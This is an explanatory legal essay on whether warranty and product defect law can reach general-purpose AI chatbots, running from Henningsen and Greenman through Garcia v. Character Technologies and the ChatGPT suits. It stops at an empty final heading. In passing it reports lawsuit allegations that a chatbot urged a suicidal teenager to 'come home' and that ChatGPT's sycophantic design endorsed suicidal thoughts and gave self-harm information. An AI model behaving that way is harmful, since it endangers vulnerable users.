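# Can warranty and product defect law hold general-purpose AI systems to a standard of fitness?

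## What do warranty law and defect law require, and why is general-purpose AI hard to fit into them?

People recover for bad products mainly under warranty law and product defect law. Warranty law is part of contract law and covers promises about a product's quality, which either the seller makes or statutes add to the sale. Defect law is part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and covers products that injure people or damage their property. Judges and legislators shaped both around products like cars, carpets and power tools, which people buy for a known use. A general-purpose AI system is a chatbot or agent that a company builds on a large language model and sells for many tasks, so it has no single known use.

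Suppose a woman pays a monthly fee for a chatbot. It drafts a letter to her landlord that is so clumsy she throws it away. Later it gives her a wrong tax rule, and she relies on it in her tax return and owes a penalty. She then asks how much of a painkiller her father can take with his other medicines. The dose it gives is too high, and he ends up in hospital. Her father suffers the worst injury, but he is not a subscriber. Which law applies to each failure depends on what the company promised, to whom, and what kind of harm followed.

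### Promises about quality, duties about safety

American warranty rules come mostly from Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of goods. The Code is a model statute, and all fifty states have adopted much of it, according to Fortnow and Kim in *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services*. The Code provides for three warranties.

An express warranty is a specific promise or description by the seller that becomes part of the bargain. Under the Maine Legislature's *Express warranties by affirmation, promise, description, sample*, a plain statement of fact about the goods can be enough. Merchantability is an unstated, or implied, promise that goods are "fit for the ordinary purposes for which such goods are used". In the version on the New York State Senate's *Implied Warranty* (2014) page, it comes with any sale by a merchant who deals in goods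 of that kind, unless the parties exclude it. Fitness for a particular purpose is also an implied warranty. Under the Delaware Code's *Implied warranty; fitness for particular purpose* (2023), it arises only if the seller has reason to know the buyer's special purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill or judgment to choose the goods.

A buyer who proves a breach can get a refund or damages. The warranty mainly protects that buyer, but the official comment to the Code leaves courts free to extend it to other people.

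Defect law deals with injuries caused by defective products. Its standard American formulation comes from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes "Restatements", summaries of the common law that courts often find persuasive. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open textbook, reprints the current definitions from the Third Restatement of 1998. A manufacturing defect exists when a product departs from its intended design, like a car that leaves the factory with a cracked steering part. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so every copy has it. The Restatement defines it as a foreseeable risk that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. Failure to warn means missing or inadequate warnings or instructions about foreseeable risks. The claimant need not be the buyer, and Lumen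 Learning, another open textbook, notes that courts have let even bystanders sue.

In negligence, the claimant must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the claimant must show that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the harm, and the maker's care is no defense. Claimants rarely have to choose one theory at the outset. In the typical case, according to the University of Iowa's *Products Liability*, they plead warranty, negligence and strict liability together.

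On these definitions, the clumsy letter is at most a warranty matter, since it hurt nobody and cost its user only part of a subscription fee. The overdose looks like a case for defect law, and the father's claim would not depend on who paid for the chatbot. The tax penalty is harder to classify because the loss is purely financial, which suggests a contract claim, but the company probably never promised anything about that tax rule. All of this assumes that a chatbot counts as a "product" or "goods", which Fortnow and Kim treat as contested.

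### How strict liability grew out of warranty

The two bodies of law overlap because strict product liability began as warranty law. In May 1955 Claus Henningsen bought a new Plymouth for his wife, Helen. Ten days after delivery, she was driving it at about 20 miles per hour on a smooth road when she heard a crack, the steering wheel spun, and the car hit a brick wall. The crash damaged the front end too badly for anyone to tell which part had failed, and the trial judge dismissed the negligence claims for lack of proof.

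That left warranty, where the obstacle was privity, the rule that only the parties to a contract can sue on it. Chrysler had sold the car to a dealer, the dealer had sold it to Claus, and Helen had signed nothing. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors, Inc.*, Justice Francis (1960) held for the New Jersey Supreme Court that when a manufacturer puts a new car on the market and promotes it to the public, it gives the final buyer an implied warranty, even without privity. Francis reasoned that the privity rule dated from a time when maker and buyer often met face to face and the buyer could inspect the goods. Mass advertising and dealer networks had changed those conditions, and he concluded that the losses should fall on those able to control the danger or spread its cost. The New Jersey Courts' *Products Liability* (2020) recounts that the court also extended the warranty to family members and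 others who drove the car with the owner's consent, and that it chose a warranty theory to spare claimants the difficulty of proving a distant manufacturer negligent.

Three years later California's Supreme Court moved this liability from contract to tort. William Greenman had received a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe, as a gift. While he was using it as a lathe, a piece of wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. His experts blamed inadequate set screws. The manufacturer replied that he had waited too long to give the notice of breach that the sales statute required. Justice Traynor (1963), in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.*, saw no reason to apply a rule for merchants to an injured man's claim. He held that a manufacturer is strictly liable in tort when it places an article on the market, knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect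 injures someone. The purpose was to make manufacturers bear the cost of injuries from their defective products, and he wrote that sales warranties served that purpose "fitfully at best".

William Prosser, a leading torts scholar, then turned this into a general rule. Section 402A of the Second Restatement, which the American Law Institute endorsed in 1965, made sellers liable for products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer", even if they had no contract with the injured person and had taken all possible care. Prosser had only a handful of recent cases to build on. Arnold writes in *Rethinking Design Defect Law* that he was restating an area of law "that had barely been stated in the first place", but almost every American jurisdiction adopted the rule. The Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* has since superseded section 402A, though many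 courts still use the older text.

### Fitness and safety are different questions

Because injured people can sue in tort, warranty law might have come to cover only refunds. Ford argued something close to this when it was sued by Nancy Denny, who was severely injured in 1986 when she braked to avoid a deer and her Bronco II, a small utility vehicle, rolled over. The jury found that the vehicle was not "defective" for purposes of strict liability but that Ford had breached the implied warranty of merchantability, and Denny won $1.2 million. Ford said the two findings contradicted each other.

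New York's highest court disagreed. In *Denny v. Ford Motor Co.*, Judge Titone explained that the two claims involve different tests. In a design defect case, the jury weighs the product's dangers against its overall benefits. Ford had evidence that the high center of gravity and narrow track that made the Bronco II prone to roll also helped it over logs and rocks. In a warranty case, the jury asks only whether the product is fit for its ordinary purpose. The Dennys had a marketing manual in which Ford recommended presenting the vehicle as suitable for commuting and city driving. A jury could rationally conclude that the Bronco II's benefits as an off-road vehicle outweighed its risks, but that it was still not fit for the daily driving for which Ford had sold it.

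In the same case, Titone described the weighing of risks and benefits as "negligence-inspired", because it leads the jury to judge the manufacturer's choices. He thought the warranty claim was the truly strict one, because it depends on neither the cost of a safer design nor whether the manufacturer acted reasonably. But the warranty guarantees only a minimal level of quality, so a product can meet the standard and still disappoint many buyers.

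*Denny* has limits as a precedent because it is New York law, a dissenting judge wanted a single test for both claims, and several other states have merged the claims by statute. Titone accepted that the distinction would make little or no difference in most cases. It made a difference here because the vehicle's ordinary purpose was one use and Ford justified its design by the benefit for another. Such a split is normal for a chatbot, though unusual for a car.

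A "standard of fitness" can mean that a product does its job or that it is acceptably safe, and a product can meet one standard but not the other. A chatbot that refuses every medical question is safe in that respect but no help to a nurse. One that answers such questions well 9,999 times in 10,000 could be very useful, but with enough users its wrong answers would still put people in hospital. Fitness in warranty law does include some safety, as the Bronco II case shows, but only as much as the product's ordinary purpose requires, which is hard to determine without an agreed ordinary purpose.

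### How developers build and supply a general-purpose model

General-purpose AI is hard to fit into warranty and defect law partly because of how companies make it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organizations, divides the work into six stages.

The developer, the company that trains and supplies the model, first collects and filters a vast amount of text, images and other data. The model then learns patterns from that data in pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialized chips or more. Engineers set up a process that adjusts the model's "weights", the strengths of the connections inside it, whenever it makes mistakes. They do not write rules for its answers. Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge.

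In post-training, the developer then changes the model's behavior by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding outputs that people prefer. The developer alternates between training and testing until the results meet its specifications. Much of the work of alignment, which means making the system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend and avoid harmful behavior, happens at this stage.

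At the fourth stage, the developer makes a usable system by combining the model with other parts, such as a chat window, web search and filters that block harmful requests or answers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that contains several models and many other parts.

The developer then releases the system. Customers may use it through an app or through a programming interface, which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Some developers also publish the weights for anyone to download. A business that builds the model into its own product or service, or uses it to serve others, is called a deployer. In the last stage, the developer monitors the system's performance and keeps changing it by training it further, adding components or giving it access to new databases.

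### Where the older categories strain

Section 402A, the Third Restatement and the warranty statutes contain assumptions that fit a car well and a chatbot badly. The most obvious is that a product has a use. Fortnow and Kim observe that developers train programs like ChatGPT for general purposes, with no specific task or industry in mind. Users type requests for letters, tax answers and drug doses into the same text box. In *Henningsen*, Francis repeated an earlier judge's remark that the line between the two implied warranties is often practically meaningless, because a buyer who tells the dealer he wants a car for highway driving has named a purpose that is both particular and ordinary. A chatbot user who wants help with drug doses has not named a purpose that is both. The Shopsmith was also a multi-purpose product, but it had a short list of jobs, and Traynor could rely on the fact that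 Greenman was using it as a lathe, "in a way it was intended to be used".

Language models can also respond differently to the same prompt, or to a paraphrase of it, on different trials, an instability that *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) lists among their known weaknesses. This makes it harder to distinguish a manufacturing defect, where one unit departs from its design, from a design defect, where the design itself is at fault. In *Ford v. Ledesma*, a 2007 truck case that CALI reprints, the Texas Supreme Court required proof that a product deviated from its "specifications or planned output" before a jury could find a manufacturing defect, and said that a malfunction alone is generally not enough. A developer has specifications for its model's general behavior but no planned output for a question about one man's painkillers,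 and the same weights that told him to take an overdose might give the next user the correct dose.

Timing is also a problem, because under the Third Restatement a product must have been defective "at the time of sale or distribution". Helen Henningsen's car crashed ten days after it left the showroom, and nobody at Chrysler had touched it in between. A chatbot's developer can replace the model, loosen a filter or connect a new database overnight, so the system that answers a user may differ from the one she signed up for. It may have changed again by the time an expert examines it for a lawsuit.

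The number of companies involved also makes general-purpose AI hard to fit into these laws. Section 402A covers a product that reaches the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold", and Francis described a car dealer as "a way station along the car's route from maker to consumer". Companies that deploy AI often do much more than pass a product along. Gabison and Xian find that companies selling AI agents mostly obtain their models from outside providers or adapt open-source ones, and that the providers cannot anticipate how customers will use the models. Suppose the father's dose had come from a pharmacy's AI assistant instead of the chatbot. One company would have trained the model, another might have written its instructions and connected it to a drug database, and the pharmacy would have offered it to patients. The error could have come from any of them, or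 from a combination of their work that none of them had tested.

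## Is an AI system a "product" or "goods" at all?

Whichever company caused the wrong painkiller dose, the father can use strict liability only if the chatbot is a "product". His daughter, who pays for the chatbot, can rely on the Uniform Commercial Code's implied warranties only if her subscription is a sale of "goods". If a court treats the chatbot as a service, people it harms usually have to prove negligence, and the developer holds most of the evidence about how the model was trained and tested.

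"Product" is a term in product defect law and "goods" is a term in warranty law, so a chatbot could be a product without being goods. Section 402A doesn't define "product", and its official comments only give examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The Third Restatement defines it as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, can be products if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Services, such as medical and legal help, cannot be products. A chatbot is intangible, but a company sells the same one to millions of people, as it would a water heater. In the father's case, the chatbot was also doing a pharmacist's job, which resembles a service.

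### Charts, a mushroom guide and a risk score

Courts had to decide whether a company that sells information is selling a product long before chatbots existed. In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed the main cases in a ruling on social media apps, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*.

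Some courts have applied strict liability to maps and navigational charts containing false information. Gonzalez Rogers gives the example of a captain approaching a harbor in poor visibility who relies on a mass-marketed chart for the depth of the water. If the printed depth is wrong, the error is unambiguous and endangers the ship, so the chart looks much like an ordinary defective product. The Restatement expresses doubt about this approach and says it is better to treat such an error as a misrepresentation.

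In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reached the opposite result for a mushroom guide. Mushroom enthusiasts had become severely ill after eating wild mushrooms that the guide led them to believe were safe, and they sued the publisher in strict liability. The court compared the guide to a volume of Shakespeare's sonnets. The paper and print might be a product, but the ideas and expression were not, and the guide's information had made these readers ill. The difference from a chart is not obvious, because someone deciding what to eat relies on a mushroom guide much as a captain relies on a printed depth. But courts still routinely cite *Winter* for the rule that ideas and expression are not products.

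The judges in *Winter* also remarked that "software that fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might be a product. The case did not depend on this remark, so it does not bind later courts. The description also fits a chatbot less well than a payroll program that miscalculates wages, because a chatbot's makers did not design it for any one result.

*Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) concerned something closer to AI, a statistical model that New Jersey courts used to estimate the risk of releasing defendants before trial. The model played a part in the release of a man who killed the plaintiff's son, and the plaintiff sued its designer. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, agreed with the trial judge that the model was not a product, because nobody had distributed it commercially and because the Restatement does not treat "information, guidance, ideas, and recommendations"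 as products. The second reason would help a company that sells chatbot subscriptions much more than the first, which would not help it at all, since guidance and recommendations are much of what a chatbot provides. The decision is not binding precedent, though, because the full court did not issue it.

The father's painkiller dose resembles each of these cases in some way. Like a depth on a chart, it was a number that was either right or wrong. But it was also advice about what is safe to swallow, and it came from a statistical model. On these cases alone he would probably lose, because courts treat the charts as an exception.

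### Judging an app feature by feature

The social media litigation gave claimants a way to avoid *Winter*. Hundreds of plaintiffs had sued the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat, alleging that the apps addicted and harmed children. The companies argued that their platforms were services, while the plaintiffs called them products and noted that the companies employed "product managers". Judge Gonzalez Rogers called both positions "overly simplistic and misguided". She wrote that a job title does not turn a platform into a product, and she also rejected the comparison between downloading an app and buying a container from the Container Store.

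For each alleged defect, she considered whether the feature was comparable to something tangible, and whether the complaint was about the app's design or the content people saw on it. Age checks and parental controls qualified because medicine bottles and televisions have locks for the same purpose. She compared limits on screen time to timers and alarms. The complaint that accounts were too hard to delete had nothing to do with content, and users close their accounts without an employee's help. She found the failure to label edited photos a closer question, since a label is tied to the picture it describes, but she let that claim proceed too.

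All nine defects she examined this way passed. She had already excluded the claims about the platforms' recommendation algorithms on other grounds, so she never had to decide whether those algorithms, the part of a social media app that most resembles an AI model, are products.

The outcome also depends on the state. Ohio's statute covers only tangible products, so Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the product claims under Ohio law. The parties agreed that Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina and Virginia do not recognize strict product liability. In parallel litigation in California's state courts, the judge held that social media platforms were not products but let the negligence claims go ahead, so the companies could still be held liable. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

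Chatbots are a harder test for the feature-by-feature approach because the developer builds both the controls and the model that writes the answers. On social media, users write most of the posts and the company builds the controls around them. Gonzalez Rogers had dismissed an earlier case against Netflix, over a series that involved suicide, because "without the content, there would be no claim". A claim over a wrong dose given by a chatbot would also depend on the content. But the chatbot's developer cannot say that it only passed on somebody else's words, as the publisher of a mushroom guide can.

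### A chatbot as a product: *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida took the same approach to Character A.I., a chatbot app made by Character Technologies. Users talk to "Characters", which imitate fictional people, celebrities or professionals, and can also create their own. The app has a narrower purpose than ChatGPT, but it also runs on a large language model, and users can take the conversation in almost any direction.

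Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Judge Anne Conway's order for the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) sets out the facts alleged in Garcia's complaint, which the judge had to assume were true. Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and up. He talked to characters that posed as a teacher and a "licensed CBT therapist", but mostly to ones from *Game of Thrones*, and some of these conversations were romantic or sexual.

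Within a couple of months he was addicted. He spent more time alone in his bedroom, left the basketball team and later paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the character of Daenerys Targaryen and felt he had fallen in love with her. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder, but did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the Daenerys character what it would say if he could come home right away. The app generated a reply urging him to come home, and he took his own life moments later.

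Character Technologies moved to dismiss the case, arguing that product liability law does not cover "a service like C.AI" or intangible ideas and content (quoted in Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*). Garcia replied that the app might have some aspects of a service but also had many aspects of a product.

Florida follows section 402A, which doesn't define "product," so Conway looked to other courts' decisions, including *Brookes v. Lyft*. In that case, a Lyft driver hit the plaintiff, who claimed that the driver's Lyft app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial court held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from ideas expressed in the app.

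Conway divided Garcia's complaints along the same line. Some were about content, such as the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide, and others were about design. The app did not confirm users' ages and gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content. The company had programmed the characters with human mannerisms, such as stuttering and saying "Uhm". Conway held that Character A.I. was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

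She accepted that the conversations themselves may have ultimately harmed Sewell, but reasoned that they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". Under this reasoning, people harmed by what other chatbots say can also recover, provided that a design feature made the words possible.

Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the line between an app's defects and its ideas "illusory" because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He would have held that intangible things are never products. His objection is strong when applied to the app's human mannerisms, since a stutter is both the company's design choice and part of the text Sewell read. It is much weaker when applied to the missing age check, which the company could have added without changing any adult's conversations.

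*Garcia* might help the father with the painkillers, but he would have to present the overdose as a design failure, perhaps the lack of a component that checks doses against a drug database. If courts accept such arguments freely, almost any harmful answer could support a design claim, because the developer designed the system that produced it. If they do not, the ruling covers little more than age checks, reporting tools and other controls around the model. Conway did not have to choose between these readings, because Garcia had complained about several such controls.

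### Did *Garcia* settle the question?

A court deciding a motion to dismiss considers whether the plaintiff could win if everything she alleges is true, as The Dispatch explains. Conway decided that Garcia's claims were plausible enough to continue. She did not decide whether the app was defective or whether a defect caused Sewell's death, and the company had not yet been able to present evidence on either question.

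It is harder to say whether she decided that the app was a product. Her wording is definite, and a judge can decide what "product" means without a trial because that is at least partly a legal question. But other judges have left plaintiffs to prove later that an app is a product. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc*, a tentative ruling on a similar dispute, McLaughlin (2023) accepted the plaintiffs' bare allegation that the Uber app was a product. She wrote that the allegation was sufficient at the pleading stage, but that it remained to be seen whether they could support it with evidence.

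No higher court reviewed Conway's order. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* notes that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. Character Technologies and the other defendants asked for permission to appeal early, but according to Rinkerman, Conway refused in July 2025. On January 7, 2026, the parties announced a settlement but did not disclose most of its terms. McGuireWoods, a law firm, reports that Character.AI agreed to settle several other suits that month.

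Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling settled. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes it as a sign that courts are increasingly willing to treat AI software as a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, treats it as confirmation that the social media approach now extends to AI systems. But Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), which advises defendants, says the question of whether the chatbot was a product "remained open" after the ruling.

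Arnold & Porter's description is too cautious, because Judge Conway did answer the question for the claims before her. But saying that software has a new status overstates her decision. She was one trial judge interpreting Florida law, and other courts do not have to follow her ruling. She also excluded the ideas and expressions that make up most of what people want from a chatbot.

### OpenAI says that ChatGPT is a service

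The dispute has now moved to ChatGPT, a far more general system. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. They blame a "sycophantic design", one that tends to please and validate users. In its filings OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service".

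OpenAI has made the same argument in Florida, where it faces three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It told the federal court that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, much less a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. One victim's family had argued the opposite in a complaint filed in May 2026. As Rinkerman summarizes it, the complaint relies on ChatGPT's characteristics, its general availability to the public, and OpenAI's own description of it as a product.

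Whether OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "product" or a "service" should not count for much. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that a label can be a factor but is "hollow" without more. How people get and use the system is more informative. OpenAI offers ChatGPT to the general public, and no employee writes the answers, so using it is unlike visiting a lawyer or pharmacist. But ChatGPT composes each answer for the user's request, and OpenAI runs the system on its own computers and can change it at any time, so it looks more like a service than a water heater does.

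No court has yet settled whether ChatGPT is a product. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg allowed another wrongful death suit against OpenAI to proceed in federal court, but Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he did so because parallel state proceedings would not resolve all of its claims. In May, National Law Review still listed the product-or-service question as unsettled and predicted that the answer would vary by jurisdiction. Even a ruling in the coordinated California cases would have limited reach unless an appeals court took up the question, because written decisions by California trial courts have no precedential value.

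### Is a subscription a sale of goods?

California's version of Article 2 defines goods as things that are "movable at the time of identification to the contract for sale". Courts have long been willing to treat software as goods under this definition, and Gonzalez Rogers discusses two examples. In *RRX Industries v. Lab-Con* (1985), the Ninth Circuit decided that a software system for medical laboratories was a good. In *Neilson Business Equipment Center v. Monteleone* (1987), Delaware's highest court reached the same result for a package of hardware, software and services.

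The *Neilson* package was a mixed contract, and courts commonly classify such contracts by their predominant purpose. Article 2 governs the deal if the buyer was mainly paying for goods, even if the seller also installs them or trains the staff, but not if the buyer was mainly paying for work. The Third Restatement's commentary draws a related distinction between mass-marketed software, which the Code treats as goods, and software written specially for one customer, which is a service.

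A chatbot is mass-marketed, so on that distinction it looks like goods. But a software buyer in the 1980s typically received a copy of the program, often on a computer bought with it. A chatbot subscriber receives no copy of the model. She sends a request to the developer's computers, which process it and return an answer. When she stops paying, she keeps only her old conversations. It is hard to identify any movable thing that she bought, and the predominant-purpose test does not help her much, because it assumes the transaction includes some goods.

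The plaintiffs in the social media litigation cited these software cases to argue that the platforms were products, but Gonzalez Rogers was not convinced. She read *RRX* and *Neilson* as covering certain software packages that usually included hardware and went to specific customers, and she noted that the plaintiffs had offered nothing more recent. She thought there might be "a workable analogy", but the plaintiffs had not found it. Courts have also been reluctant to treat hosted programs as products in tort cases. In *Quinteros v. InnoGames* (2022), a federal court in Washington state classed an online game as "software as a service" and not a product, and another ruling extended this to a system for monitoring prisoners' health.

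The way a company delivers its AI could therefore decide which warranties apply. If a talking toy has a chatbot inside, at least the toy itself is plainly goods. A business that buys a copy of a model to run on its own machines can argue from *RRX* that the copy is goods. The woman with the monthly subscription has the weakest case, even though she may be using the same model. Ordinary contract law would still hold the company to any specific promises it made her, but she might not get Article 2's implied warranty of merchantability, the warranty she would most want for her clumsy letter.

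### Legislation can remove the question

Legislatures can avoid this problem by naming software in the statute, as the EU has done in its revised Product Liability Directive, or by covering services too, as India did in its Consumer Protection Act of 2019. Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, explain that the Act allows product liability claims against manufacturers, sellers and service providers for a defective product or a deficient service. They think the definitions are broad enough to treat a model's developer as a manufacturer, a company that adapts the model as a seller, and one that uses it to serve customers as a service provider.

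An Indian court would therefore have less reason to spend months deciding whether a chatbot is a product. But the label still matters because the Act excludes free services, and Kumar and colleagues warn that this may leave out people harmed by free AI applications. The Act's definition of harm also excludes economic loss, so the woman could not recover her tax penalty through a product liability claim. All this is untested, since Kumar and colleagues know of no consumer cases about AI in the Indian courts.

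In the United States, a bill called the AI LEAD Act would explicitly classify certain AI systems as products, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. It would also authorize claims against developers and deployers for negligent design, failure to warn and strict liability. In February 2026 the firm called the bill's passage uncertain, but expected plaintiffs to cite such proposals as evidence that companies could foresee the risks. Defendants can also cite the bill, to argue that Congress would not need to declare AI systems to be products if they already were.

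## What can a system with no single purpose be warranted as fit for?

If a court treats the woman's chatbot subscription as a sale of goods, she still has to identify a promise the company broke. Her clumsy letter, her wrong tax rule and her father's painkiller dose all came from the same product, and Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code gives her three warranties to try. A business that buys a copy of a model to run on its own machines has the same three, and there is less doubt about whether it bought goods.

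### Three warranties and one subscription

Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-313*, a seller can create an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods, by describing them, or by showing a sample. Any of these must also become "part of the basis of the bargain", which means roughly that it helped to define what the buyer was paying for. The seller need not use the word "warrant" or intend to give a warranty. But only offering an opinion or praising the goods does not create a warranty under the New York text, Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-313*.

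The Code's official comments, which appear in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, say that express warranties rest on the "dickered", or negotiated, aspects of a deal. Consumers don't negotiate chatbot subscriptions, so they have to rely on the sales page and the advertisements. If the page states that the chatbot can read spreadsheets and link to its sources, and it can't, a consumer has a simple claim. But the page is unlikely to mention letters to landlords, and even less likely to mention a particular tax rule or drug dose.

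A buyer might argue that her free trial was a sample. A carpet sample shows what the rest of the roll will be like, but a good answer during a trial is much weaker evidence of how good later answers will be, because the same model can respond differently to the same question the next day. A court could more sensibly treat a trial or demonstration as a statement that the system can do the task at all.

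Section 2-315, on fitness for a particular purpose, depends on what the seller had reason to know about the buyer's purpose and reliance. In *Kent v. Hewlett-Packard Company* (2010), Judge Jeremy Fogel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that the seller must have had reason to know these things when the parties made the contract. The woman subscribed online, perhaps months before her father fell ill, and nobody at the company knew what she wanted the chatbot for. She mentioned the painkillers only later, in a prompt.

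She could reply that each monthly renewal is a new contract, and that by then her stored conversations gave the company reason to know her purpose. She would still have trouble showing reliance, because she renewed a general subscription and never asked the company to choose a medical tool for her. A hospital has a much better claim if it tells a developer's sales team that it needs a system to sort emergency patients and then buys the one the team recommends.

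Fogel also required the particular purpose to differ from the ordinary one, quoting an earlier definition of it as a use "peculiar to the nature of his business". This requirement is awkward for a product whose maker invites people to use it for nearly anything, because almost every purpose is then ordinary. Brain (2020), in *The Unnecessary Implied Warranty of Fitness for a Particular Purpose*, argues that this warranty is really an express warranty, and that abolishing it would end disputes over which implied warranty applies when the ordinary and particular purposes coincide. His proposal suits general-purpose AI fairly well, because what the buyer and seller said to each other is often the only evidence that the system had a particular purpose.

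That leaves merchantability, which needs no conversation between buyer and seller. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-314*, goods must be fit for their ordinary purposes and "pass without objection in the trade under the contract description". The full list, which Fogel reprints, includes even quality within and among units, adequate packaging and labels, and conformity to any promises on the label. A chatbot's quality is uneven, but the Code allows whatever variation the agreement permits, and according to the official comment on the D.C. Council's website, trade custom often permits a good deal. Inconsistency alone would probably not be a breach, so the woman's claim depends on the ordinary purposes of a chatbot and on what the trade accepts.

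### Does one bad function make the whole product unfit?

Courts have dealt with this question in lawsuits over phones and other devices with many functions. In September 2012 Apple released the iPhone 5 with its own map app, which mislabeled streets and landmarks and sent people to the wrong places. Apple's chief executive apologized and suggested that customers use other map apps while the company improved its own. Nancy Minkler sued, saying she would not have bought the phone, or would have paid less for it, if she had known about the app's errors.

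In *Minkler v. Apple Inc* (2014), decided by the same federal court as *Kent*, Judge Edward Davila dismissed Minkler's warranty claims for several reasons, including Apple's disclaimers and her failure to show that she had given timely notice. He added that the merchantability claim would have failed anyway. He wrote that an iPhone has "a multitude of uses", and listed phone, music player, game console and web browser. Minkler had not alleged that navigation was its ordinary purpose, or that the map app failed "a majority of the time".

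An earlier case in that court, *In re iPhone 4S Consumer Litigation*, concerned Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Apple had advertised Siri heavily when it launched the phone in 2011. One television commercial showed a guitarist asking Siri how to play chords and songs. When a buyer asked, "How do you play an A chord?", Siri offered to search the web for "how do you plan a quart?" Another buyer asked when St. Patrick's Day was, and Siri did not understand him.

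Judge Claudia Wilken dismissed the merchantability claim. The ordinary purpose of an iPhone 4S was to be a smartphone, and the plaintiffs did not allege that it was bad at making calls, sending texts or running apps. They had conceded elsewhere in their papers that it was essentially a phone. Wilken added that even if Siri was part of the ordinary purpose, it had the most basic degree of fitness, because one plaintiff admitted that it could handle requests like "find me Thai food". The court let the plaintiffs try again, but according to Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, a judge dismissed the lawsuit in 2014 and the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal in 2016.

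A failure that affects the whole product is harder for a seller to explain away, but it may still not be enough to show that the product is unfit. The computers in *Kent* froze within half an hour of a cold start, which left them unable to do anything. Fogel nonetheless called routine freezing inconvenient and found that the buyers had not shown the machines to be unfit. They had not alleged that the computers froze several times a day, lost data or had become so bad that they gave up using them. He did quote *Isip v. Mercedes-Benz*, in which a California appeals court was more generous to buyers. It held that a car which "smells, lurches, clanks, and emits smoke" over a long period is not fit for its purpose, even if it gets its owner from one place to another.

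In *Birdsong v. Apple, Inc*, the plaintiffs complained that the iPod was unsafe because it could reach 115 decibels and had neither a volume meter nor noise-reducing earbuds. Thompson (2009) wrote for the Ninth Circuit that the iPod was fit for listening to music. The plaintiffs had shown only that people could choose to use it in a risky way. They did not claim that they or anyone else had lost any hearing, and Apple had never promised that loud music was safe.

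These rulings all apply California law and were all made before trial, on the plaintiffs' written allegations. Only *Birdsong* comes from an appeals court. The rulings consistently treat a faulty function as making the product unfit only if the function is core to the product and the failure is serious. The judges took "fit" to mean a minimum level of quality, well below what Apple's advertisements had led people to expect.

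A lawsuit about Google's Nest devices may test the same rule on products with fewer functions. Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2025), filed for Alexander Kwitny and three other owners, includes a claim for breach of merchantability. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Nest Devices Fail to Respond to Voice Commands, Suit Says* (2025), the owners allege that the speakers and displays no longer respond accurately to voice commands and that Google can't or won't fix them. Voice control was an extra on the iPhone 4S, but it is most of what the buyer of a Nest Mini, a small speaker with no screen, paid for, so a judge could apply *In re iPhone 4S* and still let the owners' claim proceed.

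Google might answer that the devices worked when it sold them. Sony had some success with a similar argument after a software update stopped the PlayStation 3 from running other operating systems, which had let owners use the console as a computer. *Ninth Circuit revives consumer claims against Sony* (2014) reports that the appeals court rejected the warranty claims. Sony had promoted a ten-year lifespan for the console but had not promised that this feature would last that long, and its terms warned that updates might remove some functions. The court did revive some of the owners' consumer protection claims.

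### The core of a chatbot

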